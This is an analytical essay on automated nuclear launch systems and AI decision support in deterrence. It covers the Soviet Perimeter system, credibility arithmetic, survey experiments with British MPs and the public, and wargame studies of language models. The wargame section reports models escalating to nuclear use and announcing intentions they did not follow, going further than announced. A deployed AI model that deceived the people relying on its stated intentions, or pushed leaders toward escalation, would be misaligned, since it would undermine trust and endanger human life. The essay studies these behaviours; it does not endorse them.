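On November 13, 1984, the Soviet military tested the system. A command rocket took off from the Kapustin Yar test site, flew within radio range of missiles in Kazakhstan and relayed an order to one of them, which then flew toward a target area on the Kamchatka peninsula. US intelligence tracked both missiles, fired 40 minutes apart, but the launches looked like an unremarkable test, and tracking the hardware did not reveal the rule that governed it.

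Moscow did not explain Perimeter to Washington, and some of the secrecy continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* reports that Valery Yarynich, who helped build the system, worried that talking about it put him at risk. James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, was surprised when he heard about the system.

Historians still disagree about how automatic the Soviet nuclear launch system was. Much of the evidence comes from *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon based on interviews with former Soviet officials. It became public only in 2009, with the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. In December 1992 General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the Soviet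 missile forces' control systems, said a system was in place to launch all remaining missiles even if an attack had destroyed every leader and command centre. He said a combination of light, radioactivity and overpressure would trigger it without anyone pushing a button.

Nine months later Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, said that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger and that his institute's director and a senior party official had approved it. By his account, Marshal Sergei Akhromeev then rejected it on the advice of Korobushin, a general he trusted, and the trigger "was never realized". If Surikov was right, Korobushin had helped to stop the automatic system before he told Hines and colleagues about it. Another general, Andrian Danilevich, said that planners had dropped the idea because it could start a nuclear war by accident.

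Horowitz and colleagues note that the denials may refer only to a fully automatic version. That would reconcile most of the testimony, since the General Staff would have turned down a fully automatic trigger and deployed a system that left the last step to officers. But that reading does not fit Korobushin's remark about the button, and Blair (2014) still described an apparatus that "automated retaliation". Researchers who could question the designers after the Cold War have not settled how automatic the system was, and an enemy with a few days to decide would have known much less.

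### What a secret system can do

*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) starts from Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviets switch on a doomsday machine before announcing it and an American bomber sets it off. The machine could not deter the attack because the Americans did not know about it. Similarly, the Soviet Perimeter system could have discouraged an American first strike only to the extent that Americans suspected such a system existed.

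According to former Soviet officers whose reports Horowitz and colleagues cite, Perimeter was meant to influence Soviet leaders rather than American ones. Korobushin said that satellites could detect an American launch about 30 minutes before impact, but the military did not consider an attack confirmed until radar detected it, about 14 minutes before the first warhead landed. A leader who expected the attack to destroy his means of retaliation had to decide within those minutes, possibly on a false alarm. With Perimeter on, he could wait, because if the attack was real, retaliation would follow without him. Perimeter could provide this benefit even if it was kept secret, and Americans would have shared in it, since a Soviet leader who waits is less likely to start a war by mistake.

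Perimeter may not have relieved much of the pressure to launch quickly. Korobushin said that Soviet planners based their calculations on firing while American missiles were still in the air. Blair writes that the Soviets built Perimeter but also adopted an accident-prone policy of launching on warning. Leaders who fully trusted Perimeter would have had less need for such a policy.

### How much belief is enough?

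Most rivals would be neither ignorant of an automated system nor sure of it. Let q be the probability the rival gives to the system being real and switched on, m the chance that the machine would act, and h the chance that a human leader would. The rival's estimate of the chance of a strike is then

q × m + (1 − q) × h.

With q = 10%, m = 90% and h = 5%, the rival sees a 13.5% chance of a strike (9% + 4.5%), compared with 5% without the claim. In the running example, the rival invades unless it sees more than a 10% chance of a strike, so the claim stops it even though it thinks the claim is probably false. Schwartz and Horowitz similarly conclude from their survey that a reasonable chance of automation may make a target think harder about backing down.

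To deter the rival, q has to exceed (t − h)/(m − h), where t is the rival's threshold. Here that is 5/85, or about 6%. If the rival values the ally's territory at 40 instead of 10, its threshold rises to 40/130, or 31%, and q must exceed 30%. A doubtful claim can therefore stop a rival who was already close to holding back, but not one who badly wants the territory.

Claiming that a machine is in charge raises the rival's estimate of the chance of retaliation by q × (m − h), where q is the probability the rival gives to the claim being true, m is the chance that the machine would retaliate, and h is the chance that the leader would. The claim therefore adds most where the rival expects the leader to back down, as in extended deterrence, where the threat protects an ally. If the rival puts both the machine's and the leader's chance of retaliating at 90%, as it might for an attack on the guarantor's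 own capital, the claim adds nothing, unless the rival plans to kill the leader first.

The calculation assumes that the claim does not change h, the rival's estimate of the chance that people would carry out the threat. But handing the decision to a machine also suggests that people would not carry it out. If the rival therefore lowers h from 5% to 1%, its overall estimate falls from 13.5% to 9.9%, and it invades.

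### Making the claim believable

The value of q depends partly on who makes the claim. Schwartz and Horowitz think that recent progress in AI makes it easy to believe that automated launch is technically possible, and that the claim would be more convincing from a country that is losing on the battlefield or from an autocrat known to distrust the military. The Soviet Union fits the last description. Blair explains that letting officers decide on a launch was unacceptable in its centralised political culture, whereas successive American presidents gave generals and admirals conditional authority to launch. A rival would therefore have had more reason to believe that a computer controlled launch in Moscow than in Washington.

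A government could also invite foreign observers to watch a computer launch an unarmed missile after a simulated explosion. This test would make a rival more likely to believe that the machine is in charge, because it would show that the machine works. It would be weaker evidence that anyone would leave the machine on in a crisis. The observers would also learn something about what the sensors respond to.

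Public statements are easier to make, and their credibility depends on the speaker's reputation. Schwartz and Horowitz expect a leader who says that a system exists and is active to be more credible because a lie could be exposed. Russian officials have usually been vaguer. In November 2020 President Vladimir Putin urged officials to keep upgrading Russia's nuclear command systems, as The Moscow Times (2020) reported. A retired general, Viktor Yesin, has told the Interfax news agency that Perimeter has been modernised, according to Russian Defense Policy's *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?*. Neither statement shows whether the system is on or whether a person or the machine takes the last step.

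A private message to the rival's leader would alarm allies less than a public declaration and could include details for the rival's spies to check. It would also be easier to disown, so without those details it should raise q less. A law requiring the armed forces to switch the system on in a crisis would be harder to reverse than a speech, but only where courts and legislators can restrain the government. Such a law would add little in an autocracy, where automation is already more plausible.

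A rival may trust what its spies steal more than anything the government announces. Schwartz and Horowitz mention human sources and intercepted communications as ways to judge a claim, but a government that wants its rival to believe in a machine can plant evidence. Cyber espionage that goes deep enough to confirm that the machine exists might also let the rival disable it, raising q to nearly 100% and cutting m to nearly zero. The owner would then keep relying on a threat the rival no longer feared. Gartzke and Lindsay warn that cyber operations against nuclear command systems can undermine deterrence and make war more likely.

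### Bluffing

A claim that a machine is in charge can deter a rival that only half believes it, so a government has a reason to make the claim without building the system. It would get the deterrent without the risk of an accidental launch. Schwartz and Horowitz think this incentive to bluff makes it even harder for governments whose claims are true to be believed.

Suppose the rival thinks that, of 200 governments in the guarantor's position, 10 would really automate their response and say so. If half of the other 190 falsely made the same claim, 10 of the 105 claims would be true. Then q, the share of claims that are true, would be about 9.5% and the rival's estimate about 13%, so it would hold back. If all 190 bluffed, q would fall to 5% and the estimate to 9.25%, and the rival would invade. The 10 honest governments would then run all the risks of automation without deterring anyone.

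If the rival calls a bluff, the claim loses most of its value. Say the rival starts with q at 10%, invades anyway, and no strike comes. A real machine would have failed to strike 10% of the time, while a human would have held back 95% of the time. By Bayes' rule, q falls from 10% to about 1.2%, and the rival's estimate of the chance of a strike in the next crisis falls from 13.5% to about 6%. A government whose real machine had malfunctioned would lose just as much credibility. Schwartz and Horowitz add that being caught in a lie would cast suspicion on future claims about automation.

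Truthful threats may make later ones more believable, but a government would find it hard to build that record. A threat that works looks the same as a threat against a rival that never intended to invade, because nothing happens in either case. The surest proof of honesty would be the nuclear strike that the threat was meant to make unnecessary. Evidence from a defector or a stolen document would be safer, but it could expose a bluff as easily as it could confirm a truthful threat.

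### Proving that a human decides

Governments that want to reassure others must show the opposite, that no machine is in charge. This is at least as hard, because a rival can find such a system more easily than it can rule one out. Schwartz and Horowitz think that compliance with a ban on automated launch would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to verify. They still favour a binding agreement, backed by domestic law, because governments would then have more to lose by breaking their promise.

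Outsiders have been wrong before about which humans can decide to launch nuclear weapons. Blair reported in 1993 that the American military held all the codes required for an all-out nuclear attack, although many people believed it needed codes from the president. Commanders traditionally had authority to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil, conditions that closely resembled the ones that triggered Perimeter.

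Promises that depend on software are also easy to undo. After the Cold War, Russia and the United States stopped aiming their missiles at each other in peacetime. Horowitz and colleagues cite reports that either country could restore the wartime targets in 10 seconds.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine a related promise, that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. One obstacle they identify is that governments' intentions change with their leaders, so even a sincere promise may not convince a rival that is thinking about the next administration. A pledge of human control has the same weakness. Patell and Guest are more hopeful when adversaries start out uncertain, because a promise then only has to make them confident enough not to attack. Under the formula, a rival that still sees a 3% chance of a hidden machine puts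 the chance of a strike at about 7.6% instead of 5%.

An inspector could confirm that an officer has to approve a launch, but not how the officer would use that power. Early in the 2003 Iraq War, US Army crews operating Patriot air-defence missiles had the final say over firing, and an inspector visiting them before the war would have found a human in control. The crews shot down two friendly aircraft because they trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar. Horowitz and colleagues cite Army investigators who found a culture of "trusting the system without question" among the crews.

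## Did automated nuclear threats move people in experiments?

No government is known to have used an automated launch system to coerce a rival. Schwartz and Horowitz therefore described such a threat to people in Britain and asked how they would respond. They ran the experiment three times between September 2023 and October 2024, twice with members of the public and once with Members of Parliament (MPs). They registered their hypotheses beforehand so they could not adjust their predictions to fit the answers.

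The scenario is the Russian invasion of Estonia described earlier, set in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025 with Russia holding large parts of the east, and Vladimir Putin is still in power. He announces that Russia will immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In the human version, Putin would make the final decision. In the automated version, Russia's AI systems would launch as soon as early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft, with a computer making the final decision. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order, and in the automated version the system is on.

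Respondents estimated the percentage chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, which measures the threat's credibility. They also rated on a seven-point scale how far they supported or opposed Britain joining its allies in crossing it, which measures the threat's effectiveness. Russia makes the threat, so the British respondents correspond to the rival in the running example.

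### The public

For the first study, Schwartz and Horowitz recruited 800 British adults through Prolific, a survey platform, and about 400 read each version. Those who read the automated version put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher on average. If automation made no difference, a gap that large would appear in fewer than one in a thousand such studies.

The automated threat was also more effective. Of those who read it, 20% (about 80 people) strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9% (about 44 people) of those who read the human version. Overall support for crossing the line changed less, staying between 42% and 47%. So at least four points of the nine-point rise in strong opposition must have come from people who would not have supported military action under Putin's own threat either. This fits the threshold arithmetic, since a 12-point rise stopped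 at most about five people in a hundred from supporting military action.

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025), an earlier version of the paper, compares the explicit nuclear threats with a vaguer warning, a comparison later moved to an appendix. All 800 respondents first read the vaguer warning, in which Putin told NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft but did not mention nuclear weapons. After reading it, 54% supported crossing the line, compared with 45% after an explicit nuclear threat of either kind. Making the threat explicit thus lowered support by nine points, while handing it to a computer lowered support by at most five. The share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon rose from 35% after the vague warning to 56% after the explicit threats.

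Schwartz and Horowitz also estimate that credibility accounts for over a quarter of automation's effect on opposition to crossing the line. That leaves up to three-quarters to other causes, possibly including fear of accidents. Respondents who read the automated version rated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake, even if NATO held back, over 13 points higher, so the extra danger of crossing the line hardly changed.

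Some of the predictions failed. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected the automated threat to make Russia seem more menacing, increase support for military spending and reduce support for nuclear disarmament, but it had no significant effect on any of these. They think an explicit nuclear threat alarmed people so much on its own that automation could add little. Explicit threats did have all three effects when compared with the vague warning. That may be the more realistic comparison, because leaders usually avoid explicit nuclear threats. A government that went straight from vague warnings to an automated threat could therefore expect a backlash.

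The automated version said that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz worried that this sentence had made an effect too easy to find. A real system might well have an override. For the second study, in February 2024, they cut that sentence and the matching one about Putin, and recruited about 1,060 adults. Participants still found the automated threat more credible. Their August 2026 article reports a difference of over 13 points in a public sample of more than 1,000, which seems to refer to this study.

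In the second study, the effect on willingness to back down pointed the same way as in the first but was no longer statistically significant. The second study had more respondents, so a shortage of data is an unlikely reason. More probably, the effect is small and depends on how firmly the text rules out human intervention. A target that suspects that humans could override the threat has less reason to back down, but this suspicion should also have weakened the credibility result, and it apparently didn't.

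### Members of Parliament

In October 2024 the polling company YouGov put the scenario to 117 MPs, using the softer wording. Labour members made up about 67% of the sample, compared with 61% of the House of Commons, and the Conservative share was almost exactly right. With so few respondents, Schwartz and Horowitz had every MP read the vague warning and then both explicit threats in random order. They could then compare each MP's answers with that MP's own earlier ones, which gives a more precise result than comparing two small groups. Schwartz and Horowitz report these averages:

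| | Vague warning | Explicit threat, not automated | Explicit threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line (seven-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental nuclear use | – | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Support for crossing the line was about nine percentage points lower when the threat was automated, a net change of about ten MPs. On the full scale, opposition rose by 0.18 points. If automation made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large about 2% of the time and a shift that large about 4% of the time. But the study tested three outcomes, and three independent tests would produce at least one result as strong as the 4% one by luck about 12% of the time. This is moderate evidence from a group that researchers rarely get to question.

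Automation did not significantly change the MPs' estimates of nuclear use or of an accident. The study had enough data to detect fairly small effects, since it found a significant difference in credibility of under four points between the vague warning and the explicit human threat. A rise of 12 points, like the one among the public, would almost certainly have shown up.

The design may have kept the MPs' answers similar, since someone who has just answered 38% may feel some pressure to repeat it. But that pressure would also have applied to the question about military action, where some MPs did change their answers. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may understand nuclear deterrence better than the public and have more faith in the testing a government would do before deploying such a system, although they concede that the average MP is far from a nuclear expert.

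The MPs' 39% estimate is surprisingly low. If they had taken the automated version at face value, they should have put the chance of a strike close to 100%, because the system was on and would launch without asking anyone. If we assume that a working machine would launch 95% of the time and Putin 38.5% of the time, then under the formula for a half-believed machine, an overall estimate of 39.1% implies that the MPs saw about a 1% chance that the machine was really in charge. They had just read that intelligence agencies had confirmed it was, so they more likely expected someone in Moscow to stop the launch, or the system to fail.

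Some may also have doubted that a leader like Putin would give up the decision. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that authoritarian leaders are even less inclined than others to hand over consequential decisions. In China, it notes, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, has the authority to launch. The MPs' answers fit this view, while the public's fit Schwartz and Horowitz's expectation that an autocrat's claim would be more believable.

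### Why back down from a threat that is no more believable?

An MP who weighs gains against losses should make the same choice in both versions if the chance of a nuclear strike is the same. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for why some MPs did not.

They suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimates for the machine, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a computer as they might with Putin. Two MPs can both answer 39% when one means "somewhere between 34% and 44%" and the other means "somewhere between 19% and 59%". The width of the range doesn't affect a simple expected-value calculation, which uses only the average, but it matters to people who lean toward the worst case. An MP who gives the top of the range three-quarters of the weight would treat the narrow range as 41.5% and the wide one as 49%. If that MP's threshold is 45%, the human threat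 fails and the automated one works.

This explanation works only if MPs dislike unknown probabilities, which economists call ambiguity aversion. Berger and Bosetti (2020), in *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, tested policymakers at the 2015 UN climate conference in Paris and found that they were generally ambiguity averse. The policymakers' skill with numbers made no difference, so even MPs who are good at statistics might react this way. However, making choices in an experiment at a climate conference is very different from making them in a nuclear crisis.

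The survey can't confirm the explanation, because MPs gave a single percentage without saying how sure they were. If the unfamiliar technology had unsettled them, they might also have rated an accident as more likely, but their estimate was less than two points higher. Schwartz and Horowitz compare the MPs' reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of eternal damnation outweighs any finite loss. But an MP who would give in to any chance of nuclear war would already have given in to Putin's own threat, which carried a 38.5% chance of it.

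The other explanation is that automation gives politicians a better excuse. An MP who had promised to defend Estonia could tell voters that nobody had foreseen a computer in charge of Russia's missiles. Research on audience costs suggests that excuses do help, but that they hardly need to be this dramatic. *Is There a Trump Effect?* describes an experiment run during the 2016 presidential transition. Both Trump and Obama could reduce the political damage of backing down from a threat by saying the retreat was "in America's interest". Even Democrats who doubted Trump's credibility accepted this justification from him. If such a bland phrase works, an explicit nuclear threat from Putin should be excuse enough, and the computer would add little.

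The first study of the public suggests that British voters might be slightly more forgiving of backing down from an automated threat, but the second shows no clear sign of this. The MPs were also answering a hypothetical question and did not have to defend their answers to anyone. Uncertainty looks like the more likely of the two explanations, since it relies on a trait that other researchers have found in real policymakers and doesn't require MPs to think about re-election during a survey.

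Automation may also have made the threat more frightening without making it more credible, by leading MPs to imagine a worse war. The survey asked about the chance that at least one nuclear weapon would be used, not about how many would follow. An MP might think that Putin would stop after one warhead but that a computer might not. Suppose the MP values a successful defence of Estonia at 10 and expects to lose 15 if Russia strikes. The highest acceptable risk of a strike is then 10/25, or 40%, so the MP would accept a 39% risk. If the MP expects a machine to do damage worth 20, the limit falls to 10/30, or 33%, and the same 39% risk is too high.

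Some MPs may also have thought the machine more likely to strike than Putin and others less likely, which would leave the average unchanged. Each MP answered both versions, and Schwartz and Horowitz have made their replication files public, so anyone can check whether the MPs who withdrew their support had also raised their estimates of the chance of a strike.

### Limits of the design

Respondents read that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on, which a real government would find very hard to establish. If the public's 12.3-point rise reflects full belief in the system, people who gave it a one-in-ten chance of being real would raise their estimates by only about 1.2 points. Schwartz and Horowitz included this assurance to compare both kinds of threat at their most convincing, and they leave the effect of doubt to later research.

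The two versions also differ in more than who decides. In the automated one, Putin makes an additional public announcement, and the intelligence agencies confirm that he has switched the system on as well as given the order. Both details could make him look more determined, regardless of how respondents view automation. A fairer comparison would give the human version an equally concrete step, such as moving warheads out of storage. The results also can't separate the effect of AI from that of automation in general, because no respondents read about a simple tripwire with a fixed rule. Such a device might have been more or less convincing than "artificial intelligence systems".

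Schwartz and Horowitz consider the scenario a fair test because some of its features should make the threats less effective and others more effective. Britain has nuclear weapons and a treaty duty to defend Estonia, and Russia has made nuclear threats over Ukraine without carrying them out, all of which should make British respondents harder to intimidate. But Russia once had a partly automated launch system and has accepted enormous losses in Ukraine, so its threats may seem more serious than another country's would. The results might differ if the United States made the threats, or if the audience were Russian or Chinese officials.

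Ordinary citizens do not decide whether to fight, though their views can constrain those who do. *Out of the Loop* cites a review of 162 paired experiments in which members of the public and elites responded in the same direction over 98% of the time, with effects of similar size in almost 90% of cases. But researchers have found unusually large gaps between the two groups on nuclear questions, and the MPs in this study differed from the public on credibility. Most MPs would also have no part in a decision to strike Russian forces. A prime minister making that decision would have secret intelligence, military advice and contact with allies.

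The answers also date from 2023 and 2024, and the public could be less or more trusting of AI today. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes a cycle in which people first expect too much of a new technology and later, as it improves, may trust it too little. Recent advances may make automated launch more believable, but people who have used AI systems daily for several years also know more about how those systems fail.

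Schwartz and Horowitz call the changes they found "meaningful but modest" and stress that large shares of both MPs and the public did not change their views. Horowitz is even more cautious about the wider question of AI and strategic stability. He writes that "we lack the evidence to make an empirical assessment" because governments have barely begun to bring AI into nuclear systems.

None of the three studies tested AI decision support. The human version did not mention whether Putin had consulted a machine, so the 12.3 points measure the difference between a threat that depends on a person and one that triggers automatically. A leader who decides after taking AI advice belongs on the human side of that comparison, and the experiments don't show whether the advice would make people think he was more or less likely to act.

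## Does taking advice from AI make a government look more willing to act, or less?

A leader who consults software before deciding can still back down, so the rival has to guess what the software will recommend and whether the leader will go along with it. Let r be the chance that the system recommends carrying out the threat, and w the chance that the leader simply does what it recommends. Otherwise the leader decides as if there had been no advice, and carries out the threat with probability h. The rival's estimate of the chance of a strike is then

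w × r + (1 − w) × h.

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance (h) that a leader would strike without AI advice, and that the leader gives the advice 50% of the weight in the decision (w). If the rival expects the system to recommend a strike 10% of the time (r), its estimate of the chance of a strike falls to 20%. If it expects 60%, its estimate rises to 45%. The change is w × (r − h), so AI advice makes a threat more believable only when the rival thinks the system is more likely to recommend a strike than the leader is to order one without it. The weight w affects the size of the change but not its direction.

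The same software can push credibility either way, depending on what the rival already expects of the leader. With w at 50%, the rival's estimates are:

| What the rival expects of the leader alone | System recommends a strike 10% of the time | System recommends a strike 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (an attack on a distant ally) | 7.5% | 32.5% |
| 30% | 20% | 45% |
| 90% (an attack on the guarantor's own capital) | 50% | 75% |

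A cautious system makes a threat on an ally's behalf slightly more credible, because the rival had thought the leader unlikely to act, but it makes a threat to avenge the guarantor's own capital much less credible. In the running example, the rival invades unless it sees more than a 10% chance of a strike, so it still invades when that chance rises from 5% to 7.5%.

Using a single figure for w also means assuming that leaders accept advice to strike as readily as advice to hold back. Suppose a leader inclined to back down follows advice to strike only 10% of the time, while one inclined to strike follows advice to hold back 60% of the time. If the leader alone would strike 30% of the time (h) and the machine recommends striking 60% of the time (r), advice to strike adds 4.2 percentage points (60% × 70% × 10%) and advice to hold back removes 7.2 (40% × 30% × 60%). The rival's estimate falls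 from 30% to 27%, even though the machine recommends striking twice as often as the leader would strike alone.

### How closely would a leader follow the advice?

The opposite of automation bias is *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is right. A rival will assume a high w if it expects automation bias and a low w if it expects algorithm aversion.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested how future American officers respond to advice from AI and from humans. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point looked at pictures of aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds and decided whether each was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, either from an AI algorithm or from a human analyst, and could change their answer. Some of the recommendations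 were wrong. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022, all of whom were 25 or younger and had attended university.

In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the AI's advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on its recommendation 3.9% of the time, compared with 9% for the public. Those figures include rounds in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

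They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. The 45% probably overstates people's distrust, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer and left nothing to change. The cadets played 1,180 easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44% of them, or roughly 519. The analysis covers 516, which is nearly every round with advice.

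The cadets were influenced more by how well the adviser had been tested than by whether it was a machine. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told it was still in testing. The rates for AI and human advisers were almost the same, at 6.5% and 6.1%. A rival should therefore assume a somewhat higher w for a system it knows has been in service for years than for one the armed forces have just bought.

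Serving soldiers have shown a similar reluctance. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in July in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real AI targeting system. The abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Aversion fell when the system explained its recommendations.

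If political leaders react the same way, they will be least willing to follow a machine when it recommends the most destructive action. As in the example above, advice to hold back would then influence them more than advice to strike. A nuclear strike would cause more collateral damage than anything in the experiments, so even a hawkish system might add little to the credibility of a nuclear threat.

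Accounts from real wars are less consistent. Press reports from Gaza said that Israeli operators approved some targets recommended by a system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds, which suggests that they relied heavily on its advice. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong and that the strikes reflected the error rates commanders had chosen to accept. They also note that in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. In 2003, Patriot crews shot down friendly aircraft after accepting their system's incorrect identifications.

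Identifying an aircraft also differs from deciding whether to fight for an ally. The cadets formed their own view before they saw the advice and could check it against a guide. A president may see the machine's assessment first, and has no guide to whether Moscow would retaliate. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, warn that people under time pressure can hardly verify such recommendations independently, which should raise w. But the Carnegie Endowment (2024) expects leaders in a crisis to be reluctant to hand over the final decision, and suggests AI could help challenge their assumptions.

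A leader also hears from generals, ministers and diplomats, who may have read the AI's output and argued over it. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) cites an experiment by Wayne and colleagues in which groups at first judged an adversary to be more resolved than individuals did, and then revised that judgment less in response to new information. The AI would have less influence on the decision if the advisers had already made up their minds.

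If w is only 8%, the cadets' figure for wrong advice, AI support hardly affects credibility. A system that recommends a strike 60% of the time raises the estimate for a threat on behalf of an ally from 5% to 9.4%, and the rival still invades. But credibility depends on what the rival believes w to be, and its analysts are more likely to have read about over-reliance on AI in the Minab school strike than about West Point cadets. The rival could easily overestimate how closely American leaders follow AI advice.

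### What would the machine recommend?

Nobody outside a government knows what its classified systems would recommend in a nuclear crisis, so researchers have tested commercial language models instead. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had models play the leaders of imaginary countries, and all of them escalated, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear attacks. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario shifted their choices.

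In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer games with newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers that resembled the Cold War superpowers, in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do, truthfully or not, and then chose its action. Both sides moved at the same time, and their options ranged from complete surrender to full-scale nuclear war.

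In 20 of the 21 games (95%), at least one side chose an option at or above the level that Payne labels tactical nuclear use. That count includes threats of a strategic nuclear strike, which rank higher on the scale, so a nuclear weapon may have been used in fewer games. Full-scale nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme option, but a rule that simulated accidents by sometimes making a player's choice more extreme changed it to full-scale war. *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions how Payne designed and interpreted this rule.

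The models' actions matched their announcements about 70% of the time. Claude did what it had announced in 84% of cases at low levels of escalation, but at the middle levels it went further than announced in 70% of cases. For a real government, that pattern would make threats more believable, because rivals would learn to treat each warning as a minimum. GPT-5.2 escalated more when games had a deadline, reaching the tactical nuclear level every time and winning 75% of those games. Without a deadline, it reached that level 17% of the time and lost every game against the other models.

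The models also usually did not back down when threatened. After a nuclear threat or attack, the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time, and no model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. If the rival's leader takes advice from a similar model, the guarantor's threat might fail even if it is credible, because the model would recommend standing firm.

The rules of the game encouraged some of this behavior. Each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The text given to the models also described one of the two leaders as having a high tolerance for risk and a doctrine of massive retaliation. The models were playing the leaders themselves, whereas decision support only advises leaders.

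In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the company Scale AI, asked AI models for advice directly. They wrote 76 scenarios about escalation with a real nuclear-armed state as the decision-maker. Eight models, including GPT-5.2 and newer versions of Claude and Gemini than Payne's, each chose one of five recommendations: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The researchers asked every question five times with the options in random order.

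The models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of their answers, and Claude never did, but they recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model. A government that followed such advice would threaten nuclear attack far more often than it carried one out, which would make its threats look like bluffs. With w at 50% and r at 2%, the rival's estimate of the chance that the government would carry out a threat made on behalf of an ally falls from 5% to 3.5%.

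That calculation treats the 2% as r, which is not quite right. A model that recommends making a threat has not yet been asked what the government should do if the rival ignores it. Its advice might be more hawkish then, because backing down would damage the government's reputation. Jensen and colleagues also have no human answers for comparison, so their results can't show whether the models are more or less hawkish than real leaders.

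The two studies' results differ partly because they count different things. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices each, so even if every choice had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, 47% of the games would include at least one. Reaching 95% would take a chance of about 9% per choice. The rest of the gap probably comes from Payne's scoring, his deadlines and opponents who kept escalating. Real crises can also have deadlines and determined opponents, so the lower figure isn't necessarily more realistic.

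The advice also depended on the country receiving it. Averaged across the models, nuclear threats and nuclear use made up 31% of recommendations to North Korea, 20% to Pakistan and 10% to the United States, the lowest share among the nine countries. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of these differences may be strategically sensible, since Pakistan's doctrine threatens early nuclear use. Even so, AI advice may add the least credibility to American nuclear threats, which most need it when they protect an ally. CSIS's earlier *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* tested models on 400 foreign-policy scenarios and also found wide variation among them.

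RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes simulations closer to the running example. Leo Keay gave a model American doctrine, historical cases and findings from human exercises, then ran hundreds of versions of crises such as a war over Taiwan in 2030. Nuclear first use tended to occur when the United States was about to lose the regional war, well before its own survival was in danger, and it usually stayed limited. Human exercises showed a similar pattern. If official systems behaved similarly, r would be low at the start of an invasion and rise as the ally's defences collapsed.

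A known end date also made models more aggressive in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), in which four models played 320 games that could end in war. War broke out in 65% of the ordinary games and in every game where the players knew the tenth round would be the last. Letting the models communicate lowered the rate from 65% to 42.5%. But the experiment doesn't measure how often a model would advise a president to carry out a nuclear threat.

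Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between models show how language models behave but provide little evidence about human conflict. Wargames exist to study human judgment, which a game without people leaves out. This is a strong objection to using Payne's results to predict how two governments would behave. It is a weaker objection to using them to estimate r, because r is a fact about the model. However, a model may answer differently when asked for advice than when it plays a leader.

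They also suggest a reason for the models' aggression. The classic books on nuclear strategy focus on threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence requires it. The training data rarely includes their private doubts. A model may therefore have learned from decades of official threats that states carry them out, and may advise a leader accordingly. If so, r would be higher than h because the model's advice would be based on threats that the rival doubts.

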